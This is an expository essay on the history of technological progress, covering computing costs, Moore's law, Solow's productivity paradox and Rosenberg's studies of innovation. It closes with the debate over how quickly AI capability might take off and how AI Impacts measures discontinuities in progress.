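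A single fault could now ruin a whole chip. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of working, a chip with 100 parts has only a 37 per cent chance. At 99.9 per cent per part, the chip's chance rises to 90 per cent. Early chips therefore cost more than the separate parts they replaced, and the main buyers were American military and space programmes, which would pay extra to save weight. Manufacturers reduced faults by keeping out dust and controlling each production step more precisely.

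By 1971 Intel could put about 2,300 transistors on one chip, the 4004. For half of these chips to work, no more than about three transistors in 10,000 could be faulty. The 4004 was a *microprocessor*, a chip that can do different jobs when given different programs, so firms no longer needed to design new circuits for every product. People before 1950 had expected a few computers to meet the whole world's needs, partly because they did not foresee these improvements in size, price and reliability.

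### How Nordhaus compared clerks with computers

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He defined one unit of computing power as that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He measured early machines mainly by their speed of addition, and if a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.

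Later computers differ in more than speed, so he also used formulas that count other features. One of them, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

power = [6 + log₂(*memory*) + *w*/2] / [(7*a* + *m*)/8],

where *w* is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once, *a* the time for an addition and *m* the time for a multiplication. The top line estimates how much information each operation involves. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the newest machines, Nordhaus used standard sets of test programs, and he linked all these measures into one series.

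A series with so many links could drift, so he tested it on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. The machine did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60. It was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the linked series. He calculated the cost of a calculation by adding running costs to a yearly charge for the machine, assuming interest and depreciation of 10 per cent each and 2,000 hours of use.

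The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. Progress then became much faster. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into ordinary percentages and halving times.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, after inflation | Time for cost to halve |
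|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The first figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and another of Nordhaus's methods gives about 3 per cent a year before the 1940s. Both are far below the rate in the following decades. A separate statistical test puts the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

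Computing costs did not obviously fall faster after the arrival of either the transistor or the microprocessor. They fell slightly more slowly in the decade when transistors replaced tubes than in the decade before, and the slowest postwar period began four years after Intel introduced the 4004 microprocessor. Nordhaus could not explain that later slowdown. His table could miss a short burst of progress because he chose the dividing years in advance, but it gives little support to the idea that each famous invention started a period of faster progress. Each invention may mainly have let the existing rate continue after the previous technology had reached its limits.

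### Was the wartime break a jump?

Nordhaus calls the break a discontinuity, but the calculation behind the table can detect only changes in growth rate. It fits connected straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so it cannot show a sudden jump in level.

His figures for typical machines give some idea of whether there was a jump. The median cost of a calculation fell 3.6-fold from 1900–1939 to the 1940s. At the 1945–1955 rate, a fall of that size would take less than three years, so a change in growth rate could explain it without a jump. Median speed, however, rose 94-fold, which would have taken nearly ten years even at the rapid pace between the 1940s and the 1950s. Electronic switching therefore probably brought a jump in speed. The new machines cost roughly 26 times as much per second of operation, so most of the extra speed did not make calculations cheaper.

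This evidence is rough. The medians cover whole decades, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post that updates a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, instead finds one unbroken trend in calculations per dollar from 1900 to 2023. If the growth rate rose gradually throughout, a curve could fit the data about as well as two straight lines that meet at 1944. This possibility is hard to rule out because there are few reliable prices from before the war. On either reading, someone who extrapolated the progress of the 1920s and 1930s would have badly underestimated the computers of the 1960s.

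### Moore's law and the number of researchers

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size had been doubling every year. He later expected a slower pace, and most people now quote *Moore's law* as a doubling every two years. In Nordhaus's series, computing was already improving at a comparable rate twenty years before Moore's observation.

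A smooth trend like this might look like something that happens by itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing what firms spent on research by the wages of skilled workers. Their calculation starts from

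growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. By 2014 there were 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. If we count the researchers of 1971 as one unit, research productivity fell from 0.5 doublings per unit per year to 0.5/18, or about 0.028.

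If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, and progress had become harder only because chips were already so dense, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21 or 22. Chips would have become about a thousand times as dense instead of about three million times, and growth would have slowed from the beginning.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard to judge researchers by. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 33 million times, so the next doubling would add about 33 million times as much density as the first. Research productivity has therefore risen if it is measured by the density each researcher adds, since even with 18 times as many researchers, each would add nearly two million times as much as one did in the early 1970s.

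The objection is about what counts as "harder" and doesn't change the number of researchers. That number matters most to a forecaster, because Moore's law could continue only if companies kept paying for more research. Chip sales had to grow for decades to make that spending worthwhile, and a forecaster who simply extends the trend assumes that they will keep growing.

### Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Official figures supported this observation. The economic historian Paul David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that American output per hour grew by about 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3 per cent between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8 per cent between 1988 and 1996.

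Growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, slowed even more sharply. By David's figures, it averaged about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available for each hour of work rose about a trillionfold between the mid-twentieth century and 2005.

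Economists offered three kinds of explanation: the statistics might not have measured the gains, computers might have been less useful than their proponents thought, or the gains might not yet have appeared.

### The electric factory

David had argued for the third explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared an observer in 1990 who was puzzled by the computer with one in 1900 who could have been just as puzzled by electricity. Edison had opened his first central generating stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass 50 per cent until the 1920s.

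Part of the reason was the way factories were built. A steam engine or waterwheel turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Owners built strong, multi-storey buildings to keep heavy machines close to the engine. The shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some money but left the shafts, belts and buildings unchanged.

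The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment.

Few owners would tear down a sound building to get these benefits. Rosenberg explains that the early users of electric power were mainly new industries building their first factories, while older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. He reports that 25 per cent of American factories used electric power in 1910 and 75 per cent two decades later. This measure differs from David's because a factory with one small motor would count as much as one that ran entirely on electricity.

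David found that the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929 was strongly associated with the spread of electric motors on individual machines. If computers followed the same path, slow productivity growth in the 1980s did not mean they had failed. Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Computing in the late 1980s was therefore about as widespread as electric power in factories around 1900.

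Firms often used new personal computers as terminals for the mainframes they already had, which left most of the computers' abilities unused, and relatively few redesigned the work itself. The statistics also left out some improvements. For example, an airline that answered its telephones all night gave customers better service, but this did not count as extra output. Economists have since developed this idea of a delay into the "productivity J-curve" and applied it to AI.

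### Objections to the analogy

The economist Daniel Sichel explained the delay more simply, arguing that computers made up too little of the economy to matter much. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year and earned about 0.9 per cent of national income. Software grew by about 15 per cent a year and earned about 0.7 per cent. Multiplying each growth rate by its share of income gives 0.15 and 0.11 percentage points, a combined contribution of about 0.26 points to yearly growth. Crafts's figure of 0.68 points for information technology between 1974 and 1990 is higher, but still modest.

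Nordhaus makes a similar argument about earlier decades. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. Even very rapid improvement in such a small part would barely have affected the total.

David accepted that this might explain why computers had added little, but replied that it could not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing. His reply is fair, but it also weakens his own case. A slow transition to computers explains why a new source of growth had not yet arrived. The transition could explain the whole slowdown only if it had also disrupted existing work on a large scale, and David offers little evidence that it did.

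Another economist, Jack Triplett, objected that computing had become cheaper much faster than electricity ever did. Nordhaus agrees, calling this "a cheetah-to-snails comparison". Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6 per cent a year in its first half-century, while the price of computing power fell by 47 per cent a year over the six decades after the war. If price determined how quickly people adopted a technology, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the adoption of computing.

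David answered that firms buy computer services, which include software, rather than raw calculations. One estimate that included software found that the price of these services fell by only 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electricity fell at a similar rate, by 6.8 per cent a year for a decade after 1902 and then by 10 per cent a year until 1920. New software also used up much of the speed of new processors. David thought the price mattered less than the difficulty of changing everything around the machine. This seems right for factories with shafts and belts, but it is less obvious for offices, which can replace their computers without altering the building.

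David also argued that the two technologies spread at the same rate. The share of factory power from motors on individual machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computer's share of equipment services grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 1997 figure is extrapolated from the early 1990s and the two series measure quantity differently. The computer series rises partly because it counts a faster machine as more equipment, while the electrical series counts only horsepower.

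### The speed-up of 1995 and the slowdown of 2005

Productivity growth recovered soon after David's first paper. According to later official figures, American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. Economists generally credit information technology with a good part of the increase, both in the industries that produced it and in those that used it heavily, such as retailing and wholesaling. This recovery is the strongest evidence for David's argument, because he predicted it when many others doubted it would come.

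He had not predicted that the boom would be so short. In the decade after 2004, productivity growth fell back to about 1.3 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tested whether slower progress in computing was to blame. They included new types of chip and *cloud computing*, in which firms rent computers over the internet. The cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth had slowed, so the price of computing probably did not end the boom.

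The analogy with electrification was also vague about dates. Rosenberg measures a delay of about forty years between the first generating stations and the productivity gains of the 1920s. Counting forty years from ENIAC gives 1986, just before Solow complained that he could see no gains. Counting from the microprocessor gives 2011, when the boom had been over for several years. Economists in 1990 had good reason to expect a delay, but they could not use the analogy to predict when it would end or how long the gains would last.

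## 1963–1996: Rosenberg on unanticipated problems

Nathan Rosenberg (1927–2015), who taught at Stanford University from 1974, studied what happens after an invention first works. He argued that new technologies run into unexpected problems that delay their effects, and that people fail to foresee how far a technology will improve and what others will do with it. He developed this account through case studies, beginning in 1963 with the American makers of *machine tools*, the powered machines that cut and shape metal.

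### Crude first versions

The first version of a technology often works so badly that only someone who foresees the improvements can see much of a market for it. The American firms RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder, which they first saw as equipment for television stations. Households would want one only if it cost much less and a tape held much more. Some American developers saw the possibility of a household market, but according to Rosenberg their firms gave up long before they had a usable product. Matsushita and Sony then made thousands of small changes to the design and the manufacturing process, and the video recorder became one of Japan's largest exports. Rosenberg thought the crucial difference was that the Japanese firms were confident, from their manufacturing experience, that they could bring the cost down.

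Rosenberg defended Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, on similar grounds. Watson saw no large market for computers in 1949, and he may have been right about the machines of that year.

### High-speed steel

Solving one problem often exposes the next. In 1900 the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his colleagues exhibited *high-speed steel*, an alloy containing tungsten, chromium and vanadium. Cutting tools heat up as they work. Older steels kept their hardness only up to about 180°C, while the new alloy did not soften noticeably below about 590°C. Taylor's tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 at most for the older tools.

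Most factories could not use that speed. Rosenberg wrote in 1969 that their machine tools had been unable to withstand the strain or run their other parts fast enough. In the ten years after the new steel appeared, manufacturers gave lathes, which spin a piece of metal against a cutting tool, heavier beds, stronger feed mechanisms and wider driving belts. They also replaced the pulleys that set a machine's speed with gears that the operator could change by moving a lever. The gears were useful for many other kinds of work, so the redesign did more than let factories use the new steel.

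The mismatch between the new steel and the old machines was a technical imbalance, like Watt's trouble with his cylinder. The limit can also move back and forth between parts of a system. In milling machines, which cut with a rotating tool, the cutters wore out before the machine reached full power, so the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company designed a cutter that removed 50 per cent more metal per horsepower.

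A technical imbalance can delay the effect of a jump in performance. Suppose a factory cuts metal at 20 feet a minute, and a new tool could cut at 90, but the machine's frame shakes too much above 40. The new tool can cut more than four times as fast as the old one, but the factory's output only doubles. When someone builds a stiffer frame, output more than doubles again with the same tool.

Rosenberg's 1969 paper was mainly about the direction of research. Every firm wants to reduce its costs, so the desire to save money cannot explain why engineers work on one problem and neglect another. When a machine's frame shakes under a new cutting tool, engineers can easily see what to fix. Strikes and wartime shortages could also focus their attention on particular problems.

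The solutions often spread to other industries. In the 1890s bicycle makers had a fast new tool for shaping the outside of a wheel hub, but their drills cut the inside more slowly. They adopted a drill that gunmakers had already used on barrels, with a channel that carried oil to its cutting edge. As Albuquerque explains in *Nathan Rosenberg* (2017), the 1963 paper showed how machine tool firms served the makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars in turn, and carried what they learned from one industry to the next.

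Technical problems can also direct scientific research. Rosenberg's later essay *Radical Innovations* (BBVA OpenMind) describes how jet engines made supersonic airflow an important subject. More powerful jets then made aircraft fast enough for surface heat to change the airflow, which required another new field of research.

### Lasers before optical fibre

Sometimes a technology works but has little practical value until a second one exists. Rosenberg's main example of such a *complementary technology* is optical fibre, a thin glass strand that carries light signals. When physicists at Bell Labs developed the laser, the patent department there at first refused to patent it, because light waves had never mattered to communications.

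The fibres of the early 1960s lost too much light to carry telephone calls, so the lawyers could not have seen what the laser was worth to a telephone company without also foreseeing much better fibre. Rosenberg notes that even in 1981 an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

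These figures make fibre look more sudden than it was, because they leave out the better copper cables that companies laid between 1966 and 1988. AI Impacts' longer record of telecommunications shows no large jump.

The delay also varies from one use to another. Cheap electricity in the 1880s led almost at once to new ways of making aluminium, but electric motors took much longer to become common. The question of when electricity would become useful therefore had several correct answers.

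### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults appear only after long use. Like the Comet's designers, engineers at Bell Labs were learning by using. The company did important research on the structure of polyethylene because cable sheathing made from it had failed too early, according to BBVA OpenMind. It had a strong reason to investigate, since raising and repairing a cable on the ocean floor was very expensive and interrupted its revenue.

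Testing can miss such faults because it covers far fewer hours of operation than customers' use does. Suppose a manufacturer runs ten machines for 1,000 hours each, and a dangerous fault occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of operation. The tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then run 1,000 machines for 2,000 hours a year, the fault will occur about twenty times in the first year. Testing more machines would help reveal a random fault like this one, but not a fault that takes five years to develop, unless engineers knew how to speed up the wear.

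Accidents also led to discoveries that were useful in other fields. In the 1840s a hydraulic cylinder burst while engineers were raising the Britannia Bridge in Wales. The investigation improved knowledge of the crystal structure of metals, which Rosenberg says helped designers make better cast-iron guns.

### Old technologies under threat

A new technology often has to compete with an old one that is still improving. The wooden sailing ships built after steamships appeared needed smaller crews, and their better hulls let them sail faster and carry more cargo for their size. Gas lamps improved the most shortly after the electric light bulb arrived.

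Even modest improvements to an old technology can delay its replacement for years. Suppose the old technology costs 100 and the new one 150, but the cost of the new one falls by 5 per cent a year. If the cost of the old one stays the same, the new one becomes cheaper after about eight years. If competition drives the makers of the old one to cut its cost by 2 per cent a year, this takes about thirteen years.

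In 1969 Rosenberg suggested that firms respond this way because a threat to their existing position may get more attention than a chance of doing better. But the examples do not show that the threat caused the improvements, and Rosenberg conceded in 1996 that the timing "may have been coincidental". A good test would compare an industry's progress before and after the rival appeared, and compare it with progress in similar industries that faced no rival.

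### Uses nobody planned

Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a way to reach places that wires could not. He expected his customers to be shipping companies, navies and newspapers that wanted to send private messages over long distances. For them, it was a drawback that anyone with a receiver could listen, but broadcasting depends on this. When someone first proposed broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. David Sarnoff of the American company RCA had much less technical knowledge than Marconi, but he saw that radio could bring news and music into every home.

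People often think of a new technology as an addition to the one they already know. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. In the 1830s and 1840s, many people expected railways to serve mainly as feeders to the canals.

Other uses emerge only after a product is on sale. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s they were using them for more than twenty disorders. Lasers came into use in surgery, printing, navigation and cloth cutting.

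### The criticism of Schumpeter

Rosenberg thought Schumpeter had made the spread of a technology look too easy. Schumpeter's entrepreneurs act on very poor information, but once they succeed, "mere imitators" can follow. Rosenberg replied that commercial introduction settles some questions and raises others, such as how much the product will improve, what else it needs and who will want it. Usher had made a similar objection in 1955.

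Schumpeter's theory of booms relies on imitators arriving in large numbers soon after the pioneer, but they are more likely to arrive at different times if they have to solve difficult problems of their own. Albuquerque notes that Rosenberg was sceptical of fifty-year waves, although his studies became important to economists who believed in them. Rosenberg did accept creative destruction. In the 1980s, for example, optical fibre suddenly damaged the prospects of communication satellites, which were quite new.

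Rosenberg also cited surveys by the publisher McGraw-Hill, which found that about 80 per cent of spending on research and development went to improving existing products. This shows what most researchers were doing, but not how much each kind of work achieved, since a cheap breakthrough could be worth more than years of expensive improvement.

The economist John Enos's study of oil refining is better evidence. Kline and Rosenberg report in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that Enos examined four major new refining processes and separated the savings from introducing each process from the savings from later improvements. Introducing the processes reduced costs by an average of 1.5 per cent a year, and the later improvements reduced them by considerably more. Kline and Rosenberg also report that power stations needed 7 pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds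 in the 1960s, an improvement of about 4 per cent a year, which they attribute to many small changes.

### Innovation with feedback

Rosenberg and the engineer Stephen Kline wanted to replace what they called the *linear model* of innovation, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. In their alternative, the *chain-linked model*, innovation usually begins with a possible market and a design. Engineers then work out the details, test the design, revise it, and put it into production. At any stage, they can return to an earlier one because of what they have learned, including from customers.

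The Boeing 707 shows why this feedback matters. It reached the market before its main American rival, the Douglas DC-8, but Kline and Rosenberg thought Boeing's speed in correcting early misjudgements about the aircraft's size and range was perhaps even more important.

The chain-linked model places scientific knowledge alongside the whole process of innovation. An engineer who wants to design an engine that burns less fuel first considers the devices he knows, then asks colleagues, reads the literature and consults experts. He needs new research only if all of this fails. Engineers have also managed without much theory. When Kline and Rosenberg were writing, nobody had an acceptable mathematical analysis of how a bicycle and its rider stay upright, but people had been improving bicycles for a century.

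Research sometimes comes first, and Kline and Rosenberg gave semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering as examples. They considered such cases rare but important because they can create whole industries. Their model therefore allows for breakthroughs, but it contains no quantities, so it cannot be used to predict how many times a team will have to return to an earlier stage.

### Two kinds of underestimate

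Two of Rosenberg's claims are easy to confuse but have different implications for a forecast. People will expect change too soon if they underestimate a technology's problems, and they will expect too little change in the long run if they underestimate its later improvements and uses.

Kline and Rosenberg compared underestimating problems to climbing a mountain with a "false summit", a point that looks like the top but has more mountain beyond it. Suppose a team expects to finish after solving one problem, which will take a year, but each solution has a 70 per cent chance of revealing another problem of the same size, however many the team has already solved. The project will take 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, on average, and has a one-in-six chance of taking more than five. A team that has just discovered its fourth problem should still expect to need another 3.3 years.

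The low forecasts for computers in the 1940s were mainly mistakes of the other kind, but computers also illustrate the delay. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect a new technology to achieve less at first than enthusiasts predict, and possibly more eventually.

Neither claim implies that capability improves smoothly. Years of gradual progress on a technology's components can lead to a sudden change in the technology itself, as with the turbojet.

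Rosenberg did not think history could provide reliable probabilities. He suggested that "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because decision-makers had no useful information about how likely the various outcomes were. If he was right, his examples are a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow change as well as fast change.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Aghion and Howitt, tried to account for both jumps and gradual improvement. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he called radically new ideas without clear precedent *macroinventions*, and the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques *microinventions*. He thought microinventions accounted for most productivity gains but would run into diminishing returns unless macroinventions kept opening new areas for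 them.

Mokyr also thought that the two kinds of invention have different causes. Microinventions usually come from deliberate search, so they respond to prices and profits. Macroinventions depend more on luck and individual insight, which makes them harder to predict. Mokyr's distinction is close to Usher's between acts of skill and acts of insight, but Usher thought even a great invention was built from many small insights.

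Mokyr classifies inventions by how new the idea is, so a macroinvention need not be a discontinuity in performance. Newcomen's engine was the more original idea, but Watt's improved version brought the jump in fuel efficiency.

Rosenberg used an economic definition. At a Stanford conference in 1994, he suggested that a major innovation is one that "establishes a new framework for the working out of incremental innovations", according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. This definition treats breakthroughs and small improvements as complementary, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the improvements have appeared. Mokyr's categories may have a similar limitation. In a comment on Rosenberg's 1996 paper, Mokyr compared technological change to the evolution of species and said that biologists cannot recognise a new species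 as it begins to form.

### What would count against Rosenberg

Rosenberg acknowledged the weakness of his evidence. In 1969 he wrote that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing", and in 1996 he described his discussion as "anecdotal". He had deliberately chosen many of the century's most important innovations. The economist Luc Soete, another commentator on the 1996 paper, wondered whether historians pay most attention to technologies whose effects were surprising.

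Studying only successful technologies makes people look too pessimistic about new ones. Suppose experts consider 100 inventions and expect each to be moderately useful. Seventy-five fail, twenty are moderately useful, and five transform an industry. A historian who studies only those five will find that the experts underestimated every one, although they overestimated 75 others. Rosenberg said that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Mokyr added that many people in the mid-twentieth century had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. Rosenberg's evidence therefore supports the claim about underestimated uses only for technologies that succeed, and nobody can be sure in advance which those will be.

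This criticism applies less to the claim about underestimated problems. Many failed technologies had problems that nobody ever solved, so leaving those technologies out probably makes the difficulties look smaller than they were. But there is also a bias in the other direction. Kline and Rosenberg describe good innovators as optimists almost by definition, and optimists are likely to start the projects whose difficulties they have underestimated. A more cautious observer might have been less surprised by those difficulties.

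Uncertainty also differs between fields. Soete contrasted drug research, which involved much trial and error, with computer chip design, which followed a fairly straightforward path. Moore's law supports him. Chip engineers met new problems in every generation, but overall progress was still predictable for decades, so forecasters can sometimes predict progress without knowing what the next problem will be.

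A further difficulty is that Rosenberg defines a major innovation as one that opens the way to incremental work, so incremental work follows every major innovation by definition. Kuznets had made a similar complaint about Schumpeter's account of innovations and booms. A fair test has to measure the gains from the first version separately from the later gains, as Enos did. Studies of other industries would count against Rosenberg if they found that most of the gains usually came with the first version. So would a large collection of old forecasts in which engineers had overestimated the technical problems as often as they had underestimated them.

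Nuclear weapons fit Rosenberg's account badly. Scientists and engineers solved many problems before 1945, but the first bombs were devastating without decades of further improvement. Container shipping also fits it badly. Kline and Rosenberg say that it required only simple changes to ships and docks, and that the main obstacle was opposition from unions. Mokyr argued more generally that Rosenberg had left out resistance from people who expect to lose from a new technology.

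The role of missing complementary technologies is the hardest part of Rosenberg's account to test, because people can nearly always name one after a disappointment. In 1996 Rosenberg suggested that they might explain why computers had raised American productivity so little, and that the main benefits could still be to come. Soete replied that he was becoming suspicious of such arguments from history. The boom that had just begun supported Rosenberg's suggestion for a while, but he had not said which missing technology would end the delay. A forecaster using his account would need to name the missing technology in advance and then check whether progress followed.

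## 2008–2021: The AI debate turns to the historical record

Rosenberg picked his examples and admitted that they proved nothing by themselves. The people who argued about AI in 2008 used history in much the same way. From 2015, AI Impacts tried to be more systematic by collecting data on many technologies and counting the sudden jumps in progress. It found more jumps than its lead researcher had expected, but the count depends heavily on which trends the group chose and how it extended them.

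### Sudden and slow takeoff

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a sudden *takeoff*, meaning AI's rise from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would either quickly run out of improvements or improve very rapidly, and that steady progress would require an unlikely coincidence. He also thought general intelligence might resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear.

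Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements by different teams. Teams buy, copy and learn from each other's work, so he doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. He did think AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, as farming and industry had done, with many firms sharing in the growth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. These definitions do not specify when a takeoff begins or ends.

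In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

Suppose world output is 100 and has been growing by 4 per cent a year. If growth rises to 20 per cent, output reaches 207 after four years, and the takeoff counts as slow even if output then doubles in a single year. If growth instead stays at 4 per cent, output reaches only 117 after four years, and the takeoff counts as fast if output doubles in the fifth.

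Christiano's slow takeoff would still be faster than any economic growth the world has seen. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now takes twenty years or more to double. His test also measures economic output, not AI capability, so it would miss a dangerous system that nobody had yet used to produce much.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AI takeoff in late 2021, in blog posts and finally in a few hours of online chat. Christiano, known as a gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the exchange. Both men expected very rapid progress once AI could do everything people can do, but they disagreed about how much would change before then.

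Christiano argued that if someone can build a machine in a year, someone can usually build a slightly worse one a little sooner, and that many firms will try if the machine is very valuable. He therefore expected very powerful AI to transform the economy some years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky accepted that technologies have forerunners, but argued that this doesn't make their arrival gradual, since the forerunners may be too weak to matter.

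Aviation supports Yudkowsky here. Lilienthal's gliders came before the Wright Flyer, but neither could carry people anywhere useful, so nobody could run a transport business with them. Steam supports Christiano. Newcomen's engines wasted coal, but they could drain a mine, and mine owners bought them for half a century before Watt improved them.

Christiano argued reasonably that AI is more like the pump, since a system that can do part of a job saves its user some work. The number of people working on a technology matters too. The Wright brothers could leap ahead from their workshop in 1903 partly because so few others were working on powered flight. One team will find that harder in a field where many large companies are competing.

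### Reasons to expect a jump in AI

In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments that AI would progress discontinuously around the arrival of AGI. It found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

One argument for discontinuous AI progress comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans build cities and send rockets to the Moon. If a small change in the brain made so much difference, a small change in an AI system might too. AI Impacts replied that evolution did not select for skill at science or technology. It favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard humans may not be so far ahead of earlier species. Someone who had bred apes for technical skill might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and humanlike but somewhat weaker abilities. Human success may also owe more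 to language, which lets groups build on each other's discoveries, than to individual intelligence.

This reply assumes that AI researchers work directly on the abilities they want. If they train a system for one task and other abilities appear as a by-product, the comparison with evolution becomes stronger.

A related argument is that extra computing hardware might bring disproportionate gains, because human brains are much larger than chimpanzees'. AI Impacts answered that if hardware were such good value for money, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human-level AI.

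Intelligence might also depend on one key insight, whose discovery might take AI from weak to powerful in one step. Evolution seems to have found this insight fairly quickly, which suggests that it could be simple. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. A supporter of the argument would need to show that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Watt's separate condenser is a mixed example, because it was a simple idea that brought a jump in fuel efficiency, but later engineers achieved most of the gain.

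Researchers may already have the key insight. Some people think it is *deep learning*, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. If so, the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment, which would normally bring gradual progress.

Yudkowsky's last gear suggests a different reason for a jump. An AI system that lacks one essential component might be as useless as half a word processor, however good its other parts are. AI Impacts discusses this as one way AGI might "start high", meaning that even the first working version would be very capable. It replies that the older and broader measures it uses as a test, such as people's ability to turn resources into profit, rarely jump. It adds that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then people already show that a lesser general intelligence can work.

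Human intelligence shows that a lesser general intelligence is possible, but not that developers will build one before they build something much better. In 2018, nobody could test whether a system with good language and perception but little ability to manage its own thinking would be nearly as useful as a complete one or hardly useful at all.

Smooth technical progress can also cause a sudden rise in usefulness, as it did when aircraft gained the range to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts thought competition would often prevent a sudden rise in value for money. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as valuable as one that fires just below that speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, and buyers would pay a much higher price for it. The speed of guns would jump without a similar jump in value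 for money. This argument requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance, and AI Impacts did not know how well the evidence supported it.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

Several of AI Impacts' replies depend on large jumps being rare, but when it gave these replies, it had verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how it extended the search.

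The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and chose measures for which they could find data. They converted each new record's gain into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the time that had passed since the previous record. For a measure that doubles every *T* years, a rise from *x*₀ to *x*₁ over *t* years is a discontinuity of

*D* = *T* × log₂(*x*₁/*x*₀) − *t*.

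If a measure doubles every ten years, a sixteenfold jump is four doublings, or 40 years of progress. If the previous record was five years old, the discontinuity is 35 years.

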